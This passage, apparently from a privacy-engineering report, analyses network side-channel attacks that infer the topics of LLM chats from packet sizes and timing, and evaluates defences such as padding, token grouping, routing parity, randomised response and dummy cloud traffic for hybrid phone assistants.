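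At the same speed, a user would wait six seconds for a 300-token reply sent all at once. That delay could matter a great deal to someone in crisis, although a developer could store a helpline number on the phone and show it during the wait. One large message should need less data than hundreds of small ones, each with its own overhead, although Weiss and colleagues also list extra bandwidth as a drawback of this method.

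McDonald and Bar Or designed their fake packets to resemble real ones. Their program measures the average gap between packets in a recording, then inserts fakes at random intervals that average half that gap. It picks each fake packet's size from the range found in the real traffic. It adds no delay to the real tokens.

With constant-rate sending, the server sends packets of the same size at fixed intervals and fills them with dummy data when the model has no text ready. If the packets stop when the reply ends, an observer can count them to estimate the reply's length, so the server has to keep sending for a set time. McDonald and Bar Or describe this as strong protection but did not test it, because they preferred a defence that would not slow the reply. They also mention NetShaper, which adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals and guarantees differential privacy. Its operator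 can accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for lower overhead.

### What providers deployed

Cloudflare added its padding in March 2024 to the models it runs and to AI Gateway, a service that passes requests to other companies' models. The gateway pads replies even if the model's provider does not. Customers did not have to change their software, because the padding is in a separate field of each message.

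The second round of fixes followed Whisper Leak. McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. By November, several other providers had declined to act and some had not replied.

According to Microsoft, OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation", which holds random text of varying length, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Microsoft copied OpenAI's field for the models on its Azure cloud service. OpenAI's field is on by default and adds a small amount of data, according to the company's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*. Developers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI.

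Microsoft says the padding on Azure reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk, but it was judging its own fix, and both Whisper Leak researchers work there. The company still advises users who are worried about privacy to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, and choose models that don't stream their replies. A VPN can hide the destination from someone on the same Wi-Fi but doesn't necessarily change the packets' size or timing.

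### Whisper Leak before and after the defences

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and the defences helped it less than they helped other models. The scores are again AUPRC.

| Defence | Service | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft Azure | New recordings with and without padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
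| Groups of five tokens | OpenAI | Simulation on recorded traffic | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets | OpenAI | Simulation on recorded traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Fake packets protected some other models much more. When the attack used only packet sizes, its score fell from 90 to 72 percent for xAI's Grok 3 mini and from 88 to 71 percent for DeepSeek R1 on Azure, but rose from 81.0 to 81.7 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When it used only timing, its score fell by at most eight percentage points on any model.

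In the simulations, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most models. Yet the attack worked almost perfectly against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose servers already sent tokens in groups nearly this large. This may be because the simulations used groups of a fixed size, whereas the size of a real server's groups may vary with the text and give the attacker another clue.

The padding result is also hard to interpret. In the later round of the experiment, padding lowered the classifier's score against GPT-4o mini on Azure from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. McDonald and Bar Or collected the padded and unpadded recordings in parallel, so this drop is probably real. But in the main experiment, the same kind of classifier scored 91.3 percent without padding. The two unpadded scores therefore differ by more than the drop from padding.

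A classifier score of about 93 percent may be low enough to be safe for a cloud chatbot but too high for a hybrid assistant. The best classifier in the main experiment scored 93.4 percent against the same Azure model. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if ordinary conversations outnumbered sensitive ones 10,000 to 1 and the classifier were set to find half of the sensitive ones, only 0.4 percent of the conversations it flagged would be sensitive. That implies it would wrongly flag about 1.2 percent of ordinary conversations.

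Suppose instead that a router escalates selectively, so that one in ten escalated requests is sensitive. Assuming, as before, that the classifier makes mistakes equally often on escalated requests, it would flag 50 of the 100 sensitive requests in every 1,000 escalated and about 11 of the 900 others, so about 82 percent of its flags would be correct. If padding leaves an attacker with a classifier this good, Microsoft's judgement that the risk is no longer practical does not apply to an assistant with such a router.

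### Where padding fails to reach the user

Padding protects only the connection it is applied to. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model may receive padded replies but pass them to the user one unpadded token at a time. In the NetEcho study, Zhang and colleagues found that popular tools for building chatbots did not support padding on this last connection. When they set up such a chatbot with padding only between the model and the chatbot's server, their classifier still chose the correct one of ten medical topics 91.6 percent of the time.

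A company that makes both the phone's software and the cloud service can avoid this problem by removing the padding only on the phone. A company that rents its cloud model from another firm and relays the replies through its own server would have to pad them again.

Even when padding reaches the user, it may not hide how many tokens the model produces at a time. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that padding reduced their attack's accuracy to about what it achieved from these token counts alone. The table therefore roughly indicates how much padding would help each service. The figures are for medical topics, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

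| Service | Token counts and lengths | Token counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service for developers (GPT-4o) | 73.0% | 11.0% |
| Another company's chatbot built on GPT | 92.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek's service for developers | 93.7% | 72.6% |
| The researchers' chatbot with speculative decoding | 91.6% | 77.7% |

Padding would make the attack on the two GPT services almost useless, because their token counts reveal almost nothing about the text. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once, and the researchers' chatbot used speculative decoding, in which a large model checks tokens predicted by a small one. Both send predictable text in larger groups of tokens, and padding the individual tokens does not hide the size of the groups.

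*When Speculation Spills Secrets*, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, examined this pattern in four kinds of speculative decoding. When the models chose words fairly predictably, an attacker could identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent 78 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers tested two defences, padding the packets and combining the tokens from several rounds of checking, but the abstract does not report how well they worked. In principle, both could hide how many tokens the large model accepted in each round, though padding would do so only if the server put each round's tokens in one packet and made all the packets the same size.

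Zhang and colleagues also tested adding fake packets by copying real ones to random positions in the recording. With 10 percent more packets, the classifier was still right more than 80 percent of the time in all six tests. With 50 percent more, accuracy fell below 25 percent in four of the tests but stayed above 80 percent for the chatbot built on GPT. Doubling the number of packets reduced accuracy to between 12 and 39 percent.

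Grouping tokens protected the wording of replies more than their topic. Against OpenAI's service for developers, NetEcho's reconstructions of medical replies had an average semantic similarity of 0.89 to the originals, compared with 0.86 for the stored conversations from which the attack started. For legal replies, the reconstructions scored 0.81, slightly below the stored conversations' 0.84. The attack did improve the character match for medical replies, from 0.32 to 0.47. NetEcho's threshold for success is lenient, so its 95.6 percent success rate on this service's medical conversations is weak evidence of how well the defence works.

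NetEcho's results may not apply to OpenAI's current service for developers. Zhang and colleagues report that, as far as they know, only Cloudflare claims to pad this kind of traffic, but OpenAI states in its documentation that its padding is on by default. The researchers also did not attack the chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves, which have the strongest defence they found in use. These chatbots combine grouping with padding, so an observer sees only packets of several thousand bytes.

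### The cost of hiding a 300-token reply

McDonald and Bar Or estimate that English text averages about 4.5 characters per token, so a 300-token reply contains about 1,360 bytes of text. The table assumes that each unpadded packet has 91 bytes of overhead, as in Cloudflare's example from before its fix, and that the model generates 50 tokens per second. The waits exclude the time before the model starts generating the reply.

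| Method | Packets | Total data | Wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per packet, no padding | 300 | 29 kB | 0.02 seconds |
| One token per packet, padded to 256 bytes | 300 | 77 kB | 0.02 seconds |
| One token per packet, padded to 1,500 bytes | 300 | 450 kB | 0.02 seconds |
| Five tokens per packet, padded to 256 bytes | 60 | 15 kB | 0.1 seconds |
| The same packets at a constant rate for 30 seconds | 300 | 77 kB | 0.1 seconds |
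| Whole reply at once, no padding | 1 | 1.4 kB | 6 seconds |

Padding every token to 1,500 bytes, about the largest packet that most networks carry, takes almost 16 times as much data as sending the tokens without padding. One user would hardly notice, since a padded reply of 450 kB is smaller than a typical photograph. For a billion such replies, though, the provider would send 450 terabytes instead of 29.

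Grouping five tokens and padding the result to 256 bytes uses about half as much data as no protection, because the five tokens share one set of overhead. An observer can still count the 60 packets and work out that the reply had about 300 tokens. The constant-rate version also hides the length of any reply up to 1,500 tokens, by sending five times as much data. Sending the whole reply in one packet uses the least data, but the packet's size reveals the length of the text unless the provider pads the packet too.

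### What perfect padding leaves visible

Even if every cloud reply looked the same, an observer would still see that one had arrived. If one request in 1,000 is sensitive and the safety-driven rule escalates 2 percent of ordinary requests, perfect padding would make the topic classifier useless and cut the observer's certainty about a flagged request from 80 percent to about 4 percent. But a partner who already thought there was a 30 percent chance that a message was about self-harm would still be 95 percent sure after seeing the connection.

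Some kinds of padding could make escalations easier to detect. Packets of one size sent at regular intervals would stand out from the phone's mail and photo backups, so the observer would raise fewer false alarms. A developer who padded only the replies to sensitive messages would mark them for anyone watching. Padding all cloud replies the same way avoids this second problem, but it cannot make them look like replies from the local model, which send nothing over the network.

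## Disguising the decision to escalate

Padding leaves the connection itself visible, so a developer who wants to hide the decision to escalate has to change which requests produce a connection. The assistant can hide the decision completely by sending every request to the cloud or by sending none. In both cases p equals q, so an observer learns nothing from the decision about what the user wrote.

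### Always or never using the cloud

An assistant that always uses the cloud gives a person in crisis the stronger model every time. It also puts ordinary requests back into the network traffic, where they cause false alarms for the topic classifiers described earlier. But the cloud provider receives everything the user says, including messages a privacy-driven rule would have kept on the phone. The observer also sees the time and approximate size of every request, and the assistant doesn't work offline.

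The always-cloud rule is also expensive. On RouterBench, the benchmark Chen used to compare routers with an ideal one, GPT-4 answered 78.1 percent of prompts correctly at $3.29 per thousand prompts, and the weaker Mixtral answered 54.7 percent correctly at $0.13. These prices date from 2023 and 2024, but they show why companies want to use the strong model selectively.

An assistant that never uses the cloud sends no traffic for a network observer to watch or the provider to read, but it gives the user worse answers. In one activity-recognition task studied by Kannan and colleagues, a neural network that always stopped on the device was right about 83 percent of the time, while the rules that used the server for some inputs averaged more than 87 percent. The gap between a phone's language model and a large cloud model can be much wider, and a person who mentions self-harm would always get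 an answer from the phone's weaker model.

A developer can apply either rule to one feature at a time, as Apple did with its writing tools in macOS 15.4, so that the connection reveals only which feature the user chose. This doesn't help with open conversation, where users type both mundane and sensitive messages into the same text box.

### Equal rates for every category

A router can use both models and still reveal little if it escalates every category of request at the same rate. Kannan and colleagues did this for split neural networks by replacing the single confidence threshold with a separate one for each category. For each category c, they chose the threshold τ_c so that

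P(confidence ≥ τ_c | category c) = ρ

where ρ is the share of inputs that the developer wants the device to handle. In the earlier example of spoken commands, "on" would get a higher threshold than "off", and both words would then exit early equally often. The device still keeps the examples it is most confident about within each category, so it loses little accuracy.

Over ten tasks, this reduced the attacker's success from 1.85 to 1.12 times the rate against random exits, and the networks' accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points on average. But the thresholds depend on the data used to set them. Kannan and colleagues tested a digit-recognition network on digits from another collection, which had been processed differently. With a target of 75 percent, the network exited early for 97 percent of the ones and 55 percent of the sevens, and the attack worked about as well as it did against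 a single threshold. An assistant would face similar changes whenever people started writing about a new subject or the developer updated the local model.

Exit patterns can also differ when their averages are equal. Kannan and colleagues proved that for any fixed rule, someone can order the inputs to reveal the most common category in every block while keeping the overall exit rate exactly on target. When they ordered a set of clothing images this way, the attacker identified that category for every block. This is a worst case, since people don't arrange their messages to help an eavesdropper, but it means that separate thresholds don't guarantee privacy.

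To break up such patterns, the researchers added chance. Their guided random exits first check what the separate thresholds recommend, then make that choice more likely without making it certain:

- If the thresholds recommend stopping, the device stops with probability ρ + α(1 − ρ).
- If they recommend continuing, it stops with probability ρ(1 − α).

The number α sets how closely the device follows the thresholds' recommendation. When ρ and α are both 0.5, the device stops 75 percent of the time if the thresholds recommend it and 25 percent of the time if they don't. Each time the network predicts the same category again, α shrinks by a tenth. When the prediction changes, α doubles, up to a limit of 0.5. If α starts at 0.5 and the network repeats its prediction ten times, the probabilities of stopping become 59 and 41 percent, close to even odds. The device also enforces a quota of early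 exits over windows of 5 to 20 inputs.

The table shows how the rules performed on the microcontroller when the attacker tried to identify the most frequent activity in each block of ten readings.

| Exit rule | Attacker's success | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 52% | 90.2% |
| Separate thresholds | 18% | 89.6% |
| Guided random exits | 12% | 89.2% |
| Purely random exits | 12% | 86.6% |

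There were only 50 blocks, so the difference between 18 and 12 percent could easily be chance. Over the ten tasks in simulation, the attacker did 1.02 times as well against guided random exits as against purely random ones. Average accuracy was about 1.7 percentage points lower than with a single threshold.

This method would work badly for an assistant. If someone kept writing about self-harm, her messages would produce a run of identical predictions, and the device would give the router's recommendation less weight with each message. Once the window's quota of cloud requests ran out, her next message would stay on the phone, however urgent it was.

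### Parity for language model routers

Chen adapted the idea of equal rates to routers that choose between language models. The rule, called length-matched parity, sorts messages into ten ranges by length, calculates the share of each range that the router sends to the strong model, and applies that share to each category separately. If the router sends 40 percent of all messages in one range to the strong model, parity sends 40 percent of the medical messages in that range and 40 percent of the others, choosing those with the highest router scores in each group.

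With accurate labels, parity reduced RouteLLM's medical gap from −0.331 to −0.001. This is close to what the rule guarantees, because Chen used the same labels to apply it and to measure the result. With a cheap classifier instead, the gap was still −0.151. The classifier flagged many non-medical messages, and some of them probably took the strong-model places that parity reserved for the flagged group. Even −0.151 is optimistic, because Chen used the same classifier to choose which messages to check for medical content.

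Parity has little effect on answer quality. On RouterBench it lowered RouteLLM's accuracy from 64.0 to 63.8 percent and left the accuracy of notdiamond-0001 at 70.6 percent, while reducing the cost of both by 2 to 4 percent. RouteLLM was already worse than random choice on this test, so it had little accuracy to lose. The ideal router is a more informative case. Its accuracy stayed at 82.1 percent under parity, while its largest gap on sensitive subjects fell from 0.106 to 0.031. A good router could therefore treat these subjects much more equally without giving worse answers overall.

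On a phone, parity would leave the part of the leak that comes from message length. RouteLLM's escalation rate for sexual messages, which tend to be long, would fall only from 80 to about 70 percent. The rate for ordinary messages would be 50 percent, so an escalation would still have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Someone who reads a company's log can already see the length of every message, but a network observer can't see the length of a message that stays on the phone. To stop the network observer, a developer should equalise the overall rates instead. A phone also has to decide on each message as it arrives, whereas Chen applied parity to a finished collection. The phone would need score thresholds set in advance for each category, and these could drift as Kannan and colleagues' thresholds did.

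Equal escalation rates work best when the categories' rates differ by accident. RouteLLM sends self-harm messages to the strong model less often than ordinary messages of the same length, so equalising the rates would improve both privacy and safety. But a safety-driven rule treats self-harm differently on purpose. To equalise the earlier rule's rates of 90 and 20 percent, the developer must either escalate 90 percent of all requests, which is nearly the always-cloud rule, or escalate only 20 percent of the sensitive ones. In the example of 1,000 requests, lowering the rate to 20 percent would leave 16 of the 20 sensitive requests with the weaker model, up from two.

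### Why pooling, fixed choices and budgets fail

Treating all sensitive subjects as one group would simplify parity, but it failed in Chen's tests because a group can have the right average while the subjects within it still differ. When Chen pooled all the flagged messages, RouteLLM's opposite gaps for sexual messages and harassment partly cancelled out, and the self-harm gap barely moved, from −0.24 to −0.22. On RouterBench, all four sensitive subjects started with negative gaps, but pooling moved the medical gap from −0.24 to +0.14 and left psychology at −0.14.

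The router could also apply its first decision to the whole conversation, which gives the observer fewer independent clues. But people who often ask about health also start conversations about it, so the AUC for identifying them from the number of strong-model calls in 20 requests fell only from 0.718 to 0.687. (The 0.718 differs from the 0.707 reported earlier because Chen divided the users differently for this test.) In an assistant, a conversation that began with a recipe and turned to self-harm would remain on the small model. Fixing one model for each user lowered the AUC further, to 0.600, but a person whose first message stayed on the phone would never reach the cloud model.

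A budget limits how far a user's total can move from a target. Chen's version overrides the router whenever the number of strong-model calls would differ by more than a set distance from half of the user's requests so far. With a distance of one, a user who has sent 20 requests must have made 9, 10 or 11 strong-model calls. The total still revealed information about who asked medical questions. The router tended to send frequent medical askers' requests to the weak model, so 60.5 percent of these users ended with 9 strong-model calls, compared with 34.4 percent of users who never asked about medicine. The AUC for distinguishing the two groups was 0.670.

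Chen then tried the strictest possible budget, which requires exactly one strong-model call in every two requests. The router decides the odd-numbered request freely, and the next request always gets the other model:

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router's choice | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Model used | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |

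After an even number of requests, every user has the same total, so someone who sees only the bill can do no better than guess. But the log still contains every odd-numbered decision exactly as the router made it. Chen's original attacker, who ignored the position of each decision in the log, reached an AUC of only 0.532 after 20 requests. An attacker who used just the ten odd-numbered decisions reached 0.730, almost the same as the 0.739 from a full log with no defence. After 50 requests, this second attacker reached 0.793.

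The table compares the defences on RouteLLM. "Benefit kept" is the router's own estimate of how much its choices improve on random ones, and this estimate is unreliable for RouteLLM. The AUCs are for using 20 requests to identify users who often ask medical questions.

| Defence | Medical gap | Benefit kept | AUC from totals | AUC from the full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.331 | 100% | 0.718 | 0.739 |
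| Parity, accurate labels | −0.001 | 99% | 0.597 | 0.610 |
| Parity, cheap classifier | −0.151 | 99% | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| One model per conversation | −0.321 | 81% | 0.687 | 0.697 |
| One model per user | −0.200 | 60% | 0.600 | 0.594 |
| Budget within one of half | −0.089 | 38% | 0.670 | 0.611 |
| Exactly half | −0.047 | 23% | 0.500 | 0.730 |

The full-log figures for the other defences were measured with the original attacker, so a stronger one might do better against those too. All the figures depend on the medical labels that failed Chen's accuracy check. Chen also devised the exact-half rule and the attack on it after seeing earlier results. Chen had named parity with the lightweight classifier plus a looser budget as the main candidate in advance, and that defence failed all four of its tests.

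With parity based on accurate labels, the medical gap disappeared, but the AUC was still about 0.6. People who often ask about health may also write their other messages in a way that the router treats differently, or some of their medical messages may not have been labelled as medical. Either way, equalising the rates for a subject does not necessarily hide the people who ask about it.

Any strict budget is also dangerous in a hybrid assistant. Under the exact-half rule, if a weather request happened to go to the cloud, the next message would have to stay on the phone, even if it was about suicide.

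### Random decisions

Gaikwad's AVEC design hides the decision by sometimes reversing it at random. As mentioned earlier, a fixed rule can't satisfy differential privacy. To see why, suppose that two messages differ in a single name or date, and the router always escalates the first and never the second. Differential privacy would require

1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. The left side is the probability of escalating the first message, and the zero is the probability of escalating the second. No finite ε makes this true when δ is small.

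Gaikwad's solution is randomised response, a method originally suited to surveys on embarrassing subjects. The device keeps the router's decision with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and reverses it otherwise. An observer's likelihood ratio for any decision can then be at most e^ε. Gaikwad also limits the attacker's advantage, the difference between how often he guesses "escalate" when that was the router's real decision and how often he guesses it when it wasn't:

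advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

Without noise the advantage can be 1. At an ε of 1, the device reverses about 27 percent of decisions, and the limit is 0.46. The gap between p and q shrinks by the same factor, so the AUC for one decision becomes

AUC = ½ + ½|p − q| × tanh(ε/2)

| ε | Decisions reversed | Limit on the attacker's advantage | Highest possible certainty, starting from 2% |
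|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.24 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.46 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.76 | 13% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.96 | 53% |

This strongly protects a single request. Under the safety-driven rule, with p at 90 percent and q at 2 percent, an ε of 1 would cut the observer's certainty after an escalation from 48 percent to about 5 percent.

AVEC adds noise to the routing decision "if released", which would be enough for a report sent to an employer or a developer. But a network observer sees whether packets leave the phone, so noise in the log won't hide the router's real decision if the phone follows it. The phone therefore has to act on the noisy decision, even when the noise has reversed it. Under a privacy-driven rule, it would send the cloud more than a quarter of the messages that the rule was meant to keep private, unless it sent fake traffic in their place.

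The protection also weakens as decisions accumulate. The limits on the likelihood ratio multiply, so ten decisions at an ε of 1 could in the worst case give a ratio of e^10, or about 22,000. Gaikwad proposes capping each user's total privacy loss and using a more precise method to add up the losses. The simulated users had caps of between 1 and 2, which one or two decisions at an ε of 1 would use up if the losses were simply added. Gaikwad acknowledges that people who reach their cap quickly may get worse service.

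Gaikwad tested AVEC only in a simulation of 30 trials, each with 100 users who sent ten queries apiece. Simple rules stood in for judgements about sensitivity and confidence. The simulation measured cost, delay and how often the device delegated, but not how much an attacker could infer from the decisions.

Chen's tests on real chat logs suggest that randomising routing decisions protects a single message much better than it protects a user's habits. In one test, Chen replaced half of RouteLLM's decisions with coin tosses. Half of the tosses agree with the router, so this reverses a quarter of all decisions, the same as randomised response with an ε of about 1.1. The medical gap halved, to −0.164, but the AUC for identifying frequent medical askers from their totals fell only from 0.718 to 0.688. The noise probably also reduced differences between users that have nothing to do with health,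 such as how often they ask for code, and these had been helping to hide the medical askers.

### The safety cost of noise

Randomised response is equally likely to reverse either decision, but the consequences are very different. If the phone sends an easy question to the cloud, the company pays slightly more and the provider reads a message it didn't need. If the phone handles a message about self-harm itself, a person at risk gets the weaker model. In the example of 1,000 requests, an ε of 1 would hold back about five of the 18 sensitive requests that the safety-driven rule escalates. Raising ε to 4 would reduce the share held back to 1.8 percent, but an escalation could then make the observer 53 percent sure that the request is sensitive.

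A developer can avoid this choice by adding noise in one direction only. The phone escalates every risky request and sends dummy escalations for some of the others. A dummy escalation is cloud traffic sent for a request that the local model answers. The phone can fill it with random data, so the provider learns nothing about the message. The figures that follow are calculated from invented rates.

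Suppose that the phone recognises all 20 sensitive requests in 1,000 and sends them to the cloud, so the defence doesn't give anyone in crisis the weaker model. Suppose also that half of the other 980 requests produce cloud traffic, either because they need the cloud or because the phone sends a dummy. The observer sees 510 connections, of which 20 are for sensitive requests. A connection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises his estimate that a request is sensitive from 2 percent to about 4 percent.

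More generally, if q is the share of ordinary requests that really need the cloud and h is the share of the rest that get a dummy, the likelihood ratio of an escalation is

1 / (q + (1 − q)h)

The table applies this with q at 2 percent. The last column is for the suspicious partner, who starts at 30 percent.

| Ordinary requests that produce cloud traffic | Dummies per 1,000 requests | Certainty after an escalation, starting from 2% | Starting from 30% |
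|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no dummies) | 0 | 51% | 96% |
| 20% | 176 | 9% | 68% |
| 50% | 470 | 4% | 46% |
| 80% | 764 | 2.5% | 35% |
| 100% | 960 | 2% | 30% |

In the last row, every request produces traffic, so the decision is as well hidden as under the always-cloud rule, but the provider can't read the messages that the phone answers. With less cover traffic, an observer who sees no traffic after a request learns that it wasn't sensitive. The rule then doesn't satisfy differential privacy, although revealing this harms the user much less than raising suspicion that a request was sensitive.

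Half coverage is much weaker against a run of sensitive messages. If someone sends six messages about self-harm in ten minutes, all six produce traffic. If the phone decided on each dummy separately, six ordinary messages would all produce traffic only one time in 64, so the observer's estimate would rise from 2 percent to about 57 percent. The phone could instead choose half of all ordinary conversations and send dummies throughout them, which would keep the ratio for a fully covered conversation at 2. But if a conversation starts without cover and then turns to self-harm, the observer will see the traffic begin partway through, so the phone would also have to start dummies partway through some ordinary conversations.

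Dummy connections also hide less over months of observation. Suppose one in five of a user's requests is sensitive. If the assistant sends dummies for half of the requests it handles on the device, 60 percent of her requests produce traffic, compared with 50 percent for someone who never makes sensitive requests. Seeing 60 connections in 100 requests would raise an observer's estimate of the probability that she often makes sensitive requests from 2 to about 13 percent. Without dummies, four escalations in 20 requests were far stronger evidence.

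### What dummies cost

With half coverage, cloud connections rise from about 40 to 510 per 1,000 requests. If each dummy imitates a reply padded to 77 kilobytes, as in an earlier example, the extra traffic comes to about 36 megabytes. That is little for one user but a lot for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The phone also uses more battery because it has to switch on its radio for requests it could have handled alone.

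The provider doesn't need to run a language model to answer a dummy request. The phone can mark the request as a dummy inside the encrypted message, and the server can return random data of a plausible length. Dummies are harder to disguise from an employer's gateway, because it logs the model and the number of tokens. A dummy would have to call the real model to look genuine in that log, and 470 calls to GPT-4 would cost about $1.55 at RouterBench's prices.

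Sending the user's actual question would sometimes be more useful than sending random data, because the phone could then show the stronger model's answer. But the provider could then read a message that didn't need to leave the device. The developer has to decide whether to protect the user more from network observers or from the provider.

Dummies work only if the observer can't tell them from real requests. If he could recognise 90 percent of them and never mistook a real request for a dummy, 47 of the 470 would still mislead him. About 87 connections would look real, 20 of them for sensitive requests, so he would be 23 percent sure about each. To prevent this, the dummies need to match real escalations in several ways:

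- The upload should have a realistic size, including any earlier conversation or screen contents that the phone normally attaches.
- It should leave the phone after the same delay as a real request. If the phone escalates risky messages at once but sends dummies after the local model has answered, the timing gives them away.
- The reply should have a believable length and pace. This is much easier if the provider already pads all its replies to a few standard shapes.
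- If the cloud model often asks the phone for more information during a task, some dummies need to imitate those exchanges as well.

Someone in the room may be able to tell a dummy request from a real one, because the local model's answer can appear on the screen before the dummy reply has finished arriving, or in a noticeably different style. Records on the phone can also undo the defence. A partner who read a report of cloud requests that left out the dummies would see exactly which escalations were real.

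Remote observers usually don't know when the user makes a request, so the phone could also send dummies when she isn't using the assistant. An internet provider would then find it harder to tell whether a connection at three in the morning came from a real request. The dummies would do little against a partner who had just watched her type. The services an AI agent contacts can similarly reveal its task, and Chen cites a 2026 system that hides those services with a limited number of decoy calls.

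### Dummies under a privacy-driven rule

Far fewer dummies are needed when the sensitive requests are the ones that stay on the phone. Under the earlier privacy-driven rule, the phone keeps 19 of the 20 sensitive requests in 1,000 and half of the ordinary ones. If it sends dummies for about nine of those 19, then ten of the 20 sensitive requests produce traffic, including the one that already goes to the cloud. That is the same 50 percent as for ordinary requests, so the observer can't learn whether a request is sensitive from whether there is traffic. This takes about nine dummies per 1,000 requests, sends no additional private messages off the device, and doesn't change which model answers each request.

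The phone has to send these dummies specifically for messages that the router has flagged as sensitive. If it sent them for half of all the messages it kept on the device, sensitive and ordinary alike, fewer messages would produce no traffic, but each one that did so would be as revealing as before. The router must also flag sensitive messages equally well on every subject. If it recognised medical messages but usually missed those about self-harm, the two kinds of message would produce traffic at different rates.

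A safety-driven rule needs far more dummy traffic because the phone can't reduce the traffic from sensitive requests without harming the people who send them. It can only add traffic to the other requests, which are much more common.

### Delays and shorter records

A system can also hide how long it took to decide. In *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed TimeGuard, which delays a network's early answers so that the response time doesn't reveal which exit it used. They designed it to stop attackers from working out whether someone's data was used to train the network, not to hide the subject of a request. They report that it fully countered the new attacks they developed.

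A hybrid assistant could use a similar delay to hide the difference between local and cloud answers from someone in the room, by holding each local answer until a cloud answer would normally have arrived. But this would make every quick question slower, and a network observer would still see which requests left the device because the delay doesn't hide the connection.

The phone could hold requests that aren't urgent and send them together at fixed times. If it uploaded one package of standard size every hour, even when it had nothing to send, an observer couldn't tell which request had needed the cloud or whether any had. This might suit summarising a long document that the user wants by the evening. It is useless for conversation, and it would be dangerous for someone who needed help immediately.

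Shorter retention protects against people who read a company's logs later. Chen found that LiteLLM, one of the gateways in the survey, never deletes its usage records by default. Another, Helicone, sets a three-month limit on the text of requests and replies in its self-hosted version, but the limit doesn't cover metadata. Chen recommends a fixed limit for metadata as well, so that a thief or a court can reach only recent records.

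Such a limit would have to be very short to prevent the attack on people who often ask medical questions. The totals from five requests gave an AUC of 0.675, compared with 0.718 from 20 and 0.769 from 50. Deleting the detailed log and keeping only the totals would not help much. The company that runs the assistant also cannot limit the records that an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network keeps.
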